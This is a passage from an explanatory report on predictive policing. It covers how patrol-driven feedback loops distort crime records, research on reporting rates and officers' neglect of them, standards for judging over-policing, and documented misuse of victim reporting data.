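The safest arrangement is for an independent organization to offer medical care, counseling and help with housing without requiring a police report. Its staff can explain what reporting would involve and accompany victims who choose to do it. The organization can judge its work by how many victims it reaches and whether they are safer, even if few of them ever contact the police. Victims who would never have called the police can get help this way, but police cannot investigate a crime they do not know about, and the offender may hurt someone else.

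## How patrols change the data that later predictions use

A forecast that sends police to a place can change the records behind the next forecast. This feedback loop requires three things: predictions affect where officers go, policing affects which crimes enter the database, and later predictions use that database. The Bogotá simulation had biased forecasts but no loop, because its patrols never altered the data.

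The middle link can work in two ways. Let r be the reporting rate and d the share of unreported crimes that police discover themselves. If officers write up everything they learn of, then

recorded crime = all crime × (r + (1 − r) × d)

Patrols can raise d by discovering more incidents. Policing can also change r by making residents more or less willing to call. District A has 100 crimes and a reporting rate of 20%. If patrols discover a tenth of the 80 unreported crimes, recorded crime rises from 20 to 28 even though actual crime has not risen. Successful outreach has the same effect on the records.

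Patrols may also deter crime, as they probably did in Pittsburgh. Deterrence lowers recorded crime, so later patrols go elsewhere. None of the simulations described below includes deterrence, so they may overstate how strongly patrols concentrate in one place.

### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug offenses, which police mostly discover themselves. They compared police records from Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of where drug users live, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly poor and non-White residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

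Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. These forecasts reproduced a pattern already in the records, without a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they included the extra incidents in later forecasts. The predicted gap in crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city then grew over time.

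Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the loop's effect but not its size in practice. The estimate of drug crime also assumes that people commit drug offenses where they live. Lum defends this assumption in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. But patrols mainly see what happens outdoors, so part of the gap between arrests and drug use may reflect where people use drugs openly. The loop doesn't depend on this estimate, because even records that began as a representative sample of crime would become unrepresentative once patrols added the crimes they discovered in some places and not in others.

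### Why patrols pile up in one area

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed the loop mathematically. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of colored balls that represents the police records. If the areas are called East and West, each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its color and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area with that color.
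3. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same color.

West's share of the balls is therefore both the estimate of its share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 11% of visits to West and 10% of visits to East. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of police to match its share of crime, so West should get 0.11 / 0.21, or 52.4%, of the visits. But if West's current share of the balls is p, its average share of new balls is

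0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

The table gives this share for several values of p. It also covers two variations of the model, one in which residents also report crimes and one that corrects for the loop.

| West's current share of balls (%) | Share of new balls, discoveries only (%) | With reports of equal weight (%) | Discoveries only, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
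| 60 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| 75 | 76.7 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| 90 | 90.8 | 65.5 | 52.4 |

When only crimes that patrols discover add balls, West's share of new balls always exceeds its current share, so its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that West's share eventually approaches 100%, even though West has barely more crime than East. If the two areas had the same crime rate, West's share would settle at a random level, and every level would be equally likely if there was one ball of each color at the start.

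The proof concerns the very long run. If the urn started with ten balls of each color and changed by the average amount at each draw, West's share would not reach 90% until the urn held about 350 billion balls. With crime rates this close, luck in the early draws would matter far more than the difference in crime.

Patrols concentrate much faster when crime rates differ more and the system discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to represent discarded records. The two areas with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Based on those rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose to nearly 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

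Reported incidents weaken the loop because residents can call about crimes in either area, wherever the officer is. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, West's share of visits settles at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The error grows with the difference in crime rates. If the rates were 20% in West and 10% in East, West should get 66.7% of visits but would get 73.2%. Giving discoveries only a tenth of the total weight would lower that to 67.5%.

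### Weighting discoveries by the chance of a visit

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely the officer was to be in that area. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in West and 100 in East, and discovers 99 crimes in West and 10 in East. Dividing each count by the chance of a visit gives 99 / 0.9 = 110 for West and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for East, which is the correct ratio. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

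In practice, Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding some discoveries at random. They keep each discovery with a probability equal to the chance that officers visit the other area, which leaves about 10 of the 99 discoveries in West and 9 of the 10 in East. Reported incidents don't need this filter because residents report them whether or not an officer is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues applied the filter to a simulation of PredPol, the share of patrols fluctuated around the correct level.

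To use this correction, a police department would have to record whether each incident was reported or discovered, and know how likely a patrol was to visit each place. Software that sends officers only to the highest-ranked boxes gives many places no chance of a visit, and no weighting can make up for missing observations. Some random patrols would solve this problem, but officers would spend time in places with little crime. Estimates for rarely visited places would still be noisy because each discovery there gets a large weight, as in East, where one discovery counts as ten.

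The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at discovering crime everywhere and that reports reflect actual crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when reporting varies between areas.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason to patrol outside hot spots. It simulates crime with the method used for Bogotá and adds a feedback loop. Depending on the version, police learned of 80% to 100% of the crimes in hot spots and 20% to 50% of those elsewhere. On average, a measure of unequal patrol allocation between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the simulation.

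The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how much inequality grew, while the rate inside them explained 5%. The researchers varied the outside rate over a wider range, which accounts for some of this difference. But a one-percentage-point change outside hot spots had almost three times the effect of the same change inside them. Victims' reports also reveal crimes, so more reporting outside hot spots should weaken the loop.

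### The developers' reply

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom co-founded PredPol, defend relying on victims' reports. They point out that most forecasting systems focus on crimes such as burglary and robbery, which police mainly learn about from the public. They concede that reported crime could also produce a feedback loop, but say the loop would lead police toward places where residents are calling for help.

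Police seldom catch burglars in the act, so crimes they discover on patrol should have little weight in burglary forecasts. The urn model then implies only a small error, which is a good reason to doubt the prediction that nearly all patrols will end up in one area.

However, departments do not always use the software this way. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the records police gave PredPol included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public. Between 2018 and 2021, four places used the software to forecast drug crimes. PredPol's chief executive said the company advises against this but lets agencies decide. A companion analysis by The Markup (2021) counted nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four places.

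The Los Angeles trial cannot show whether patrols created a feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used police analysts' maps. But for five to eight months, each police division was randomly assigned one kind of map or the other each day. An incident that officers discovered while using one kind could influence later maps of both kinds, so a loop could have affected both groups of days.

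The reply also treats calls as a good guide to where people need the police. Reporting rates differ between places, and policing can change them.

### When policing changes who calls

More police could make people more willing to report crime. Residents can easily tell an officer on their street about a theft, and they have more reason to call if they expect a quick response. The extra reports would then attract more patrols. The community policing trials in Colombia and elsewhere did not detect an increase in reporting, but they tested training, conversations and meetings rather than a larger police force.

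Police violence could make people less willing to call. In 2004, White police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, and the local press reported it in February 2005. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk studied emergency calls about crime before and after the story. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event and checks whether its level or slope changes afterward. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than they otherwise would have, and found that other cases of police violence had also reduced calls.

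Zoorob's *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020) showed that this result depends on one unusual week at the end of the data, 47 weeks after the story. An extreme value at the end of a series can change the slope of the whole fitted trend. Without that week, the same analysis found no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime. Methods that rely less on data from long after the story found no decline.

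In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) agreed that the outlier deserved scrutiny, but still concluded that calls from Black neighborhoods had fallen. They pointed out that the story appeared in February. If calls normally rise from winter to summer, people could have become less willing to report even if the number of calls held steady. This is reasonable, but the result then depends on how well the model estimates the usual seasonal rise. The Milwaukee data are therefore weak evidence that the story reduced reporting.

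A study that only counts calls also can't separate changes in crime from changes in reporting. Gunshot sensors help because they detect shots whether or not anyone calls. Brown University's *The Ripple Effects of Police Violence on Community Reporting* describes a study of 13 large American cities, which found that emergency calls fell and gunshots rose after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020.

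The drop in calls per gunshot is better evidence of a change in reporting than a count of calls alone. But City Journal's *Did George Floyd Death Weaken Trust in Cops* argues that the study may have detected a decline in policing rather than in trust. If police pulled back and shootings increased, for example, residents who heard several bursts of gunfire in one night might still call only once. Calls per gunshot would then fall even if people trusted the police as much as before. The result also may not apply to crimes such as burglary, where victims often need a police report for insurance.

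Immigration enforcement could also discourage people from reporting crimes. Victims who lack legal status, or live with someone who lacks it, may fear that calling the police will lead to deportation. Xie and Baumer found lower reporting in some immigrant areas, which fits this explanation. But language barriers or unfamiliarity with the police could produce the same pattern, so the finding does not show how much enforcement affects reporting.

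### When a correction goes out of date

Both kinds of feedback can make a corrected crime estimate wrong. Suppose an analyst measured district A's reporting rate at 20% and keeps dividing its recorded crime by 0.20. The district still has 100 crimes in every row of the table.

| What policing changes | Recorded crimes | Estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 100 |
| Police discover a tenth of unreported crimes | 28 | 140 |
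| The reporting rate rises to 30% | 30 | 150 |
| The reporting rate falls to 15% | 15 | 75 |

In the second row, the correction strengthens the loop because it counts each of the eight discoveries as five crimes. In a district with a reporting rate of 50%, each discovery would count as only two crimes. Discoveries therefore lead to the most extra patrols where people report least. The analyst can avoid this by dividing only reported incidents by the reporting rate, which gives 20 / 0.20 = 100.

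Separating reports from discoveries doesn't help in the last two rows, because the reporting rate has changed. If residents stop calling after an act of police violence, the estimate falls and patrols may leave, even though crime hasn't changed. If patrols encourage people to report, the estimate rises and leads to more patrols. The only way to fix this is to measure the reporting rate again, which is slow to do with surveys.

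### A simulated Baltimore

Simple maps of past crime can also create feedback loops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of PredPol with two forms of kernel density estimation, the common technique for mapping hot spots. One form used the past month's crimes, while the other, like PredPol, used a longer history, starting with one year.

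The researchers used Baltimore's public crime records. The paper gives the years of the data inconsistently, but the simulation covers 300 days from January 1, 2019. On the first day, each system assigned officers using all the earlier records. After that, it learned only of crimes that simulated officers discovered or, in half of the settings, that residents reported. The researchers tested every combination of three choices, for a total of eight settings:

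- 40 or 400 officers
- discovered crimes only, or discovered crimes plus reports with a reporting rate of 40%
- all crimes, or aggravated assaults only

They ran each setting 20 times and used two measures of racial fairness. The first was the difference between Black and White neighborhoods' average shares of officers. The second compared neighborhoods' shares of officers relative to their shares of crime. On average over the 300 days, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in five of the eight settings by the first measure and six by the second. Officers also discovered the largest share of crimes under PredPol in seven settings.

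But bias grew in more settings with PredPol than with the one-month maps, as the table shows. The first row covers inequality between individual neighborhoods, regardless of race.

| Settings in which bias grew (out of 8) | PredPol | One-month maps | Longer-history maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

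PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, though the racial gap in the share of officers usually changed fastest with the one-month maps. The longer-history maps generally changed most slowly. By the last day, patrols using them discovered the largest share of crimes in six of the eight settings, so PredPol could lose its advantage over a longer period, but the simulation is too short to test this.

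The racial gap narrowed when a system began by favoring one group's neighborhoods and then shifted officers toward the other's. PredPol, for example, shifted officers toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, and usually toward White neighborhoods when it used all crimes. A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the loop has stopped, because, as Semsar and colleagues point out, the gap could widen again in the opposite direction if the shift continued.

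Some of these trends may not come from feedback. The simulation used real crimes from January to late October, and crime patterns change with the seasons. None of the eight settings let the systems learn of every crime regardless of where officers went, which would have removed the feedback loop. Without that comparison, the researchers cannot separate the effect of patrols from changes in crime.

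The simulation probably also exaggerates how much crime police discover. Each officer in a neighborhood has a 50% chance of discovering each crime there, so three officers would discover 87.5% of crimes. The simulation treats police records as a complete list of crimes and gives every neighborhood the same reporting rate, so it cannot show how the systems would perform where some neighborhoods report much less than others, or where policing changes people's willingness to call the police.

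The comparison does show that replacing PredPol with ordinary hot spot maps might not prevent a feedback loop. Officers who use their experience to choose where to patrol could create a similar loop without any software.

### From simulations to police departments

Real officers may not follow the forecasts as simulated officers do. The Markup obtained arrest records from 11 departments that used PredPol and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2% of the predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. Logs in Los Angeles showed that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations.

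If officers largely ignore the forecasts, the forecasts have little effect on where they patrol, which weakens any feedback loop. But Jabri found that telling officers to patrol a box affected crime and arrests, so forecasts can change patrols in some departments. The weak correlation The Markup found doesn't rule out a loop. PredPol mostly recommended places where police already made many arrests, and officers may have patrolled them on days without predictions too. Nearly every department refused to release records of when officers visited the predicted boxes.

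To test for a feedback loop in a working system, researchers would need the forecasts, a log of patrols and a label on each incident showing whether the public reported it or police discovered it. They could hide the forecasts for randomly chosen areas from officers for several months while the software kept calculating them. If predicted crime rose in the areas where officers saw the forecasts relative to the others, the labels would help show whether discoveries or reports were responsible. Researchers could use a victimization survey in both sets of areas to separate changes in reporting from changes in crime.

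## Whether police officers correct for reporting rates

Public agencies often use forecasting software as decision support, so a person can reject its advice. This protects against a bad forecast only if the person can tell that it is bad. When a forecast is biased because victims in some places seldom call the police, the reviewer has to realize that the records are incomplete and judge how much is missing. A reviewer prone to selection neglect would treat the records as complete and so would not correct for the bias.

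### How patrols can confirm a false belief

Hübert and Little (2023), in *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing*, model a police chief who forgets that officers find more crime where they look more. The chief divides police time between two groups of equal size, for instance by choosing which neighborhoods to patrol. The number of crimes police find in a group is its crime rate p multiplied by its share of police time w. A chief who understood this would divide the crimes found by w to get p. A chief with selection neglect corrects only partly, and believes that the crime rate is

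pw / ((1 − ν)w + ν)

ν measures the neglect. When ν is 0, the chief's belief is correct, and when it is 1, the chief treats the number of crimes found as the crime rate.

The chief's beliefs determine the next patrols, and Hübert and Little work out where this feedback loop settles. In their main example, a chief with no neglect and no hostility gives each group a share of police time equal to its share of crime. Suppose that West has 10% more crime than East, as in the urn model. West's share of police time then settles at

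1.1/2.1 + (ν / (1 − ν)) × 0.1/2.1

| Neglect (ν) | West's share of police time (%) | West's crime relative to East's, as the chief believes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 57.1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 71.4 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 95.2 | 20 times |

This chief is not hostile to anyone, and the feedback loop misleads the chief only because the two crime rates differ. If they were equal, patrols would settle at an equal split and the chief's beliefs would be correct. But even if crime rates are equal, a chief who dislikes one group patrols it more, finds more crime there and comes to believe sincerely that its members commit more crime. When several officers learn from the same records, one officer's prejudice can mislead the others.

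Arrest records overrepresent some groups in this way. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* estimates that Black civilians make up 56% of people arrested in Chicago and Seattle, but about 49% of those police could have arrested.

Hübert and Little's model covers only crimes that police discover themselves. With reported crimes, unequal reporting rates are enough to mislead a chief who ignores how the data were selected (selection neglect), even without hostility or an initial difference in crime.

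### A test with Colombian captains

In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced officers make this mistake. In September 2025 they ran an experiment in Bogotá with 182 captains of the National Police of Colombia who were training for promotion. The captains had served 14 years on average. A quarter had just been station commanders, who use counts of reported crime to assign patrols.

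The captains saw the number of crime reports and the reporting rate for pairs of invented neighborhoods, and predicted which neighborhood in each pair had more crime, including crime that victims hadn't reported. For example, one neighborhood might have 120 reports and a rate of 75% (160 crimes), and the other 100 reports and a rate of 50% (200 crimes). The researchers removed all random variation from the reports, so dividing the number of reports by the rate always gave the right answer. Captains had a minute for each decision and a calculator on the screen. In each of the experiment's two parts, they could earn $5 if they had answered a randomly chosen decision correctly.

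Captains were right 77% of the time when the raw reports pointed to the correct neighborhood, but only 41% of the time when they pointed to the wrong one, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Captains who always followed the raw reports would have scored 100% and 0%, so selection neglect was not the only problem. If every decision was a proper correction, followed the raw reports or was a random guess, the two scores imply that about 18% were proper corrections, 36% followed the raw reports and 46% were guesses. Some captains may not have tried very hard. Their superiors had told them to attend, and the study's registration, *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (2025), predicted that some participants would rush through to collect the payment.

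Overlooking the reporting rates does not fully explain the captains' mistakes. In the first part, the screen also showed each neighborhood's average age, unemployment and social class, which had nothing to do with crime. Removing these distractions in the second part left accuracy almost unchanged. In one decision, captains could see only one fact besides the reports, and 36% chose something other than the reporting rate. Those who chose the reporting rate were not much better at using it. When raw reports were misleading in the second part, these captains were right 45% of the time, compared with 34% for the others.

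Weak arithmetic explains some of the errors. In the first part, misleading reports lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points among captains who made no mistakes on a short arithmetic test and by 50 points among the rest. Understanding of police data seems to matter too. Captains who said that crime reports were biased showed little or no neglect of reporting rates, while accuracy fell by 49 points among those who considered the reports reliable. But the captains answered these questions after the experiment, which may have influenced their answers.

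It is less clear whether experience helps officers correct for reporting rates. Captains who had recently planned patrols were 20 percentage points more likely than administrators to ask for the reporting rate. After controlling for age, sex, years of service and trust in the data, the difference fell to 12 points and could easily be due to chance.

### Unequal reporting and feedback

The second part used two new cities with the same distribution of crime. For some captains, reporting rates in both cities ranged from 10% to 90%. For others, they ranged from 10% to 60% in one city and from 40% to 90% in the other. When the ranges were the same, captains chose each city about half the time. When they differed, captains chose the city with more reporting 60% of the time. The cities were identified only by letters, so prejudice cannot explain this preference.

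In the last six decisions, the researchers added feedback for some captains, so that choosing a city raised its reporting rate by 15 points in the next decision, much as extra patrols might reveal more crime. Among captains who received no algorithmic advice, those with feedback repeated their previous choice 68% of the time, compared with 53% for those without feedback. The table shows how many captains chose the same city all six times. Doing so would be correct only about 3% of the time.

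| Reporting rates in the two cities | Feedback | All captains (%) | Captains without advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on average | No | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Equal on average | Yes | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| Unequal | No | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| Unequal | Yes | 37.0 | 26.6 |

The abstract of an earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), describes feedback as amplifying the bias. Feedback did make captains more likely to keep choosing one city, but this effect was no larger when reporting was unequal than when it was equal. The evidence is also thin, because only 55 captains received no advice, or about 14 in each row of the table. The 37% figure that both drafts highlight includes captains who received advice from an algorithm, which in some cases relied on raw reports.

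### Why corrected advice did not help

During the same six decisions, some captains saw recommendations from an algorithm that divided the number of reports by the reporting rate. Others saw recommendations based on raw reports, and a third group saw none. Captains who saw recommendations knew which kind of algorithm produced them. Both algorithms were slightly unreliable by design. The recommendations that corrected for reporting rates did not significantly improve accuracy in decisions where raw reports were misleading.

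To find out why, González and colleagues divided the captains by how accurate they had been before receiving advice. When raw reports were misleading, the less accurate half went against the correcting algorithm 69% of the time but against the raw-report algorithm only 18% of the time. (The draft also gives these figures as 68% and 20%.) The more accurate half tended to do the opposite. González and colleagues conclude that officers override advice when it conflicts with how they read the data themselves.

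The captains may instead have ignored the advice. The less accurate half had been right in fewer than a third of these decisions before the advice began, so they would have disagreed with accurate advice more than two thirds of the time even if they never looked at it. Displaying advice more prominently might help officers who overlook it but not officers who distrust it.

These results also complicate a test that Hübert and Little propose. They argue that accurate, trustworthy information about crime should reduce discrimination caused by selection neglect, and that if discrimination does not fall, mistaken beliefs are not the cause. But the captains had accurate reporting rates for cities they had no reason to dislike, and many still got the answer wrong. So if better information failed to change how a real police force patrols, that would not prove its officers were prejudiced.

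### How far the experiment applies to real policing

Correcting for reporting rates was unusually important in this task. The averages in the draft imply that raw reports pointed to the wrong neighborhood in about 76% of decisions in the first part and 84% in the second. In a real city, raw reports point to the wrong neighborhood only when reporting rates differ by a larger factor than crime does. The experiment therefore shows how officers perform when correction matters, but not how often their patrols would go to the wrong place.

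Correcting for reporting rates was also always right in the experiment, but it is far from always right with real estimates. The reporting rates used in the Bogotá simulation came from roughly 65 victims per district, and a commander may have good reason to distrust an estimate based on such figures.

The experiment also left out what commanders know from experience. A commander who has worked in a district for years may know that its residents rarely call the police, and allow for this without seeing a reporting rate. But the captains in the experiment had exact rates for every neighborhood, which no real commander has. According to the earlier draft, Colombian station commanders receive maps that combine all types of crime into a single count of reports.

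The study covers one country, and the researchers label the newest version preliminary and incomplete. Its main tables include only 155 of the 182 captains, with no explanation. The registered plan was for 200 to 400 officers and a second experiment, which is not reported in the draft. The plan also had 15 decisions in the second part, rather than the 12 used. The drop from 77% to 41% is large and appears in both parts of the experiment, so these problems are unlikely to overturn it. The findings on feedback and advice come from much smaller groups and need replication.

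### How officers treat predictive tools

A Dutch experiment also found that officers prefer advice that matches their own judgment. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in the advice 0.38 points lower when it went against what police would normally expect. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference to their trust.

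This effect is modest. Average trust in the unexpected advice was still between 4.7 and 5.0. Officers with more trust were more likely to follow the advice, but the estimates imply that a 0.38-point drop in trust lowers the odds of following it by about 9%. Selten and colleagues also write that automation bias, or following a computer despite evidence that it is wrong, mainly occurs in fields with a long history of reliable systems, such as aviation. Police could therefore defer more to their software if it improved.

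Some departments have barely used the software they bought. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that officers in Plainfield went to few of the locations PredPol predicted, and that officials said even those visits were coincidences. Yet the vendor's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who described training more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted boxes. Ignoring the software may have made little difference, since fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions that officers did not visit matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

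In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, by contrast, officers acted on predictions. One possible reason for the difference is that officers treat an assigned location as an instruction but a forecast on a screen as something they can ignore.

Research on other public services suggests that officials rarely defer completely to algorithms. Snow interviewed frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined algorithmic advice with their own judgment, some avoided it, and few simply deferred to it. *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. They justified disagreeing by saying that the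 algorithm relied too much on past data and lacked context.

### When human review works

Human review offers little protection when the reviewer and the software make the same mistake. A forecast based on raw reports looks sensible to an officer who also assumes that reports reflect actual crime. The less accurate Colombian captains mostly followed the raw-report algorithm and went against the corrected one. Legally requiring a person to make the final decision would not solve this problem.

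Officers can still catch errors that conflict with what they know, such as software predicting thefts at a shopping center that closed last month. The more accurate captains often rejected advice based on raw reports, so review by people who understand reporting rates could work.

Officers who override a forecast can also introduce new bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the courts, cites research finding that a defendant's race, age and employment helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. It also cites evidence that some judges outperform algorithms. A police department could record each override and its reason, then check whether officers override forecasts more often in some neighborhoods than others.

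That record would not show which overrides were right, because nobody knows how much crime went unreported. For the same reason, officers who don't account for reporting rates may never discover their mistake on the job. A department could instead test its reviewers on invented cases with known answers, as González and colleagues did, and train those who rely on raw reports before letting them make the final decision.

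## Over-policing, under-protection and other harms of misuse

A commander who reads the data correctly still has to decide how much policing a place should get. Over-policing means more police presence or enforcement than a stated standard justifies, and under-protection means less police or victim service than the same standard justifies. People who disagree about whether a neighborhood is over-policed often have different standards in mind.

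### Three standards for over-policing

The simplest standard for judging over-policing and under-protection compares police presence with actual crime. Suppose police have 160 patrol hours to divide between district A, with 100 crimes, and district B, with 60. Under this standard, A should get 100 hours and B should get 60. If police instead divide the hours in proportion to reports, with 20 in A and 30 in B, A gets 64 hours and B gets 96. Police would then be over-policing B and under-protecting A by this standard.

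The comparison does not account for what officers do with their time, so an hour spent chatting with shopkeepers counts the same as an hour spent searching teenagers. The comparison also includes crimes that patrols can hardly prevent, such as violence inside homes.

A second standard compares intrusive enforcement, such as stops, searches and arrests, with the harm it prevents. Pittsburgh's patrols did well by this standard, since serious violence fell with hardly any arrests. The patrols Jabri studied are harder to judge, because they prevented some serious crime but widened racial disparities in arrests. The criminologist David Weisburd, who reviewed an early paper by two of PredPol's founders, told The Markup that predicting crime where none occurs is destructive, because bad things can happen wherever police go. The same article cites a study in which Black and Latino boys whom police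 had stopped suffered more emotional distress afterward, which led to more delinquency. If some stops cause crime, that crime has to be subtracted from the crime that stops prevent.

*To predict and serve?* calls policing discriminatory when its harms, including worse health and more opportunities for police violence, are out of proportion to the level of crime. But harms can be in proportion to crime and still be too great if police prevent little of it. For example, twice as much domestic violence in a district does not justify twice as many street searches.

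A third standard is what residents want. They may want more officers and fewer stops, which a commander could not learn from crime figures. But residents disagree, and a commander may hear more from those who already trust the police, as in Medellín. A majority might also welcome searches that mainly affect a minority, so popular support alone does not make enforcement fair.

### When people stay silent because they fear the police

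Suppose that people in district A seldom report crimes because they fear the police, and that correcting the crime estimate for this raises the district's patrols from 64 hours to 100. The change ends under-protection if patrol levels are judged against actual crime. Its effect on harm could still be good or bad, because the extra 36 hours might deter several robberies or might lead to 50 searches and prevent nothing. Someone would also have to ask residents whether they want the patrols.

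One view is that police should respect victims' decisions not to report crimes. Victims know more about their own situation and their local officers than any model can capture, and some have good reason to think a call would make things worse. Not calling is one of the few ways they can limit their contact with police. Fully correcting for unreported crime would take that away, because the district would get the same patrols however few people called. More patrols could also make residents more afraid of police. The Markup cites a study that found that in New York neighborhoods where police used more force, residents made fewer calls to 311, the city's line for everyday problems such as potholes.

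The opposing view is that unreported crime shows police have failed to protect people. Someone who is afraid of the police may be just as afraid of being robbed. If police assign patrols based on raw reports, neighborhoods they have frightened out of reporting crime will get less protection. Even if one victim chooses not to call, the next might have welcomed an officer on the corner.

Many victims stay silent for reasons unrelated to patrols, such as thinking the crime too trivial, so silence is weak evidence for either view. The two views are also partly compatible, because police can respect a victim's decision not to report and still try to prevent the next robbery. They conflict mainly over stops and searches. If residents report few crimes because they fear officers, the better first steps are to improve officers' conduct, fund services that do not involve the police and ask residents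 privately what they want. Where street violence is too serious to wait for these steps to work, extra patrols with strict limits on searches are easier to defend than ordinary patrols or none.

### Documented and feared misuse

People could also use reporting data in ways that harm victims, either deliberately or through indifference. The research on reporting models describes no police force that has deployed one, so the documented cases in the table involve other models or ordinary police records.

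| Misuse | Status |
|---|---|
| Treating low reporting as a sign of hidden criminality | Feared |
| Discouraging complaints to improve crime statistics | Documented |
| Passing victims' details to immigration authorities | Documented |
| Finding places where police misconduct draws few complaints | Feared |
| Penalizing people who call the police often | Documented |
| Using data about victims to treat them as suspects | Documented |

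Correcting crime estimates for under-reporting could make a neighborhood look more criminal because of an assumption about its residents. Suppose two areas each have 20 reports, and a model assumes that 40% of crimes are reported in the first but only 20% in the second, because the second has more immigrants. The model will estimate 50 crimes in the first area and 100 in the second. If the second area's reporting rate is actually 40% too, the extra 50 crimes do not exist. Even if the assumed rates are correct, they describe how often victims report crimes and give no reason to suspect any particular resident. If the second area had 10,000 residents and a different one committed each of the 100 crimes, an officer who treated every resident as a suspect would be wrong about 99% of them.

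When politicians judge police chiefs by recorded crime, the chiefs can improve their figures by making crimes harder to report. In 2010, an internal New York police investigation concluded that a Brooklyn precinct had deliberately underreported crime. Dividing recorded crime by the reporting rate would not correct for this. If victims report 20 of 100 crimes and officers write up only 15, the estimate will be 75 instead of 100. A local victimization survey could expose the problem, because victims would say they had made more reports than the police recorded.

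In the United Kingdom, a 2020 inquiry by the police inspectorate and two other official bodies confirmed that police had passed victims' details to immigration authorities. A neighborhood estimate contains no names, but a map of where immigrants seldom call the police could still help officials decide where to look for people without legal status. Residents who learned that the map was used this way would have another reason not to call.

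An officer wanting to avoid complaints could use a similar map to find places where people rarely report anything, and a commander could send officers with poor records there. Either tactic would work only if people who do not report crimes also do not complain about police, which is plausible but would need to be tested separately. An oversight body could use the same map to choose where to review officers' body camera footage, instead of assuming that few complaints mean good conduct.

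### Penalizing people who call

Many American cities have nuisance property ordinances, which penalize landlords when police respond to a home too often, for instance three times in six months. Landlords can face fines, the loss of a rental permit or jail, so they often evict the tenant. *Silenced* (Golestani, 2022) describes a Pittsburgh ordinance that does not count a tenant's citations against an owner who has already begun eviction.

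In Norristown, Pennsylvania, Lakisha Briggs faced eviction after a neighbor called for help because someone had stabbed her. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization that sued on her behalf, reports that the case and a federal investigation led to the ordinance's repeal and a $495,000 payment. A study of Milwaukee citations from 2008 and 2009 found that about a third arose from domestic violence, and that more than 80% of the landlords in those cases evicted the tenant or threatened to. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) has warned local governments that punishing survivors for seeking help may violate fair housing law.

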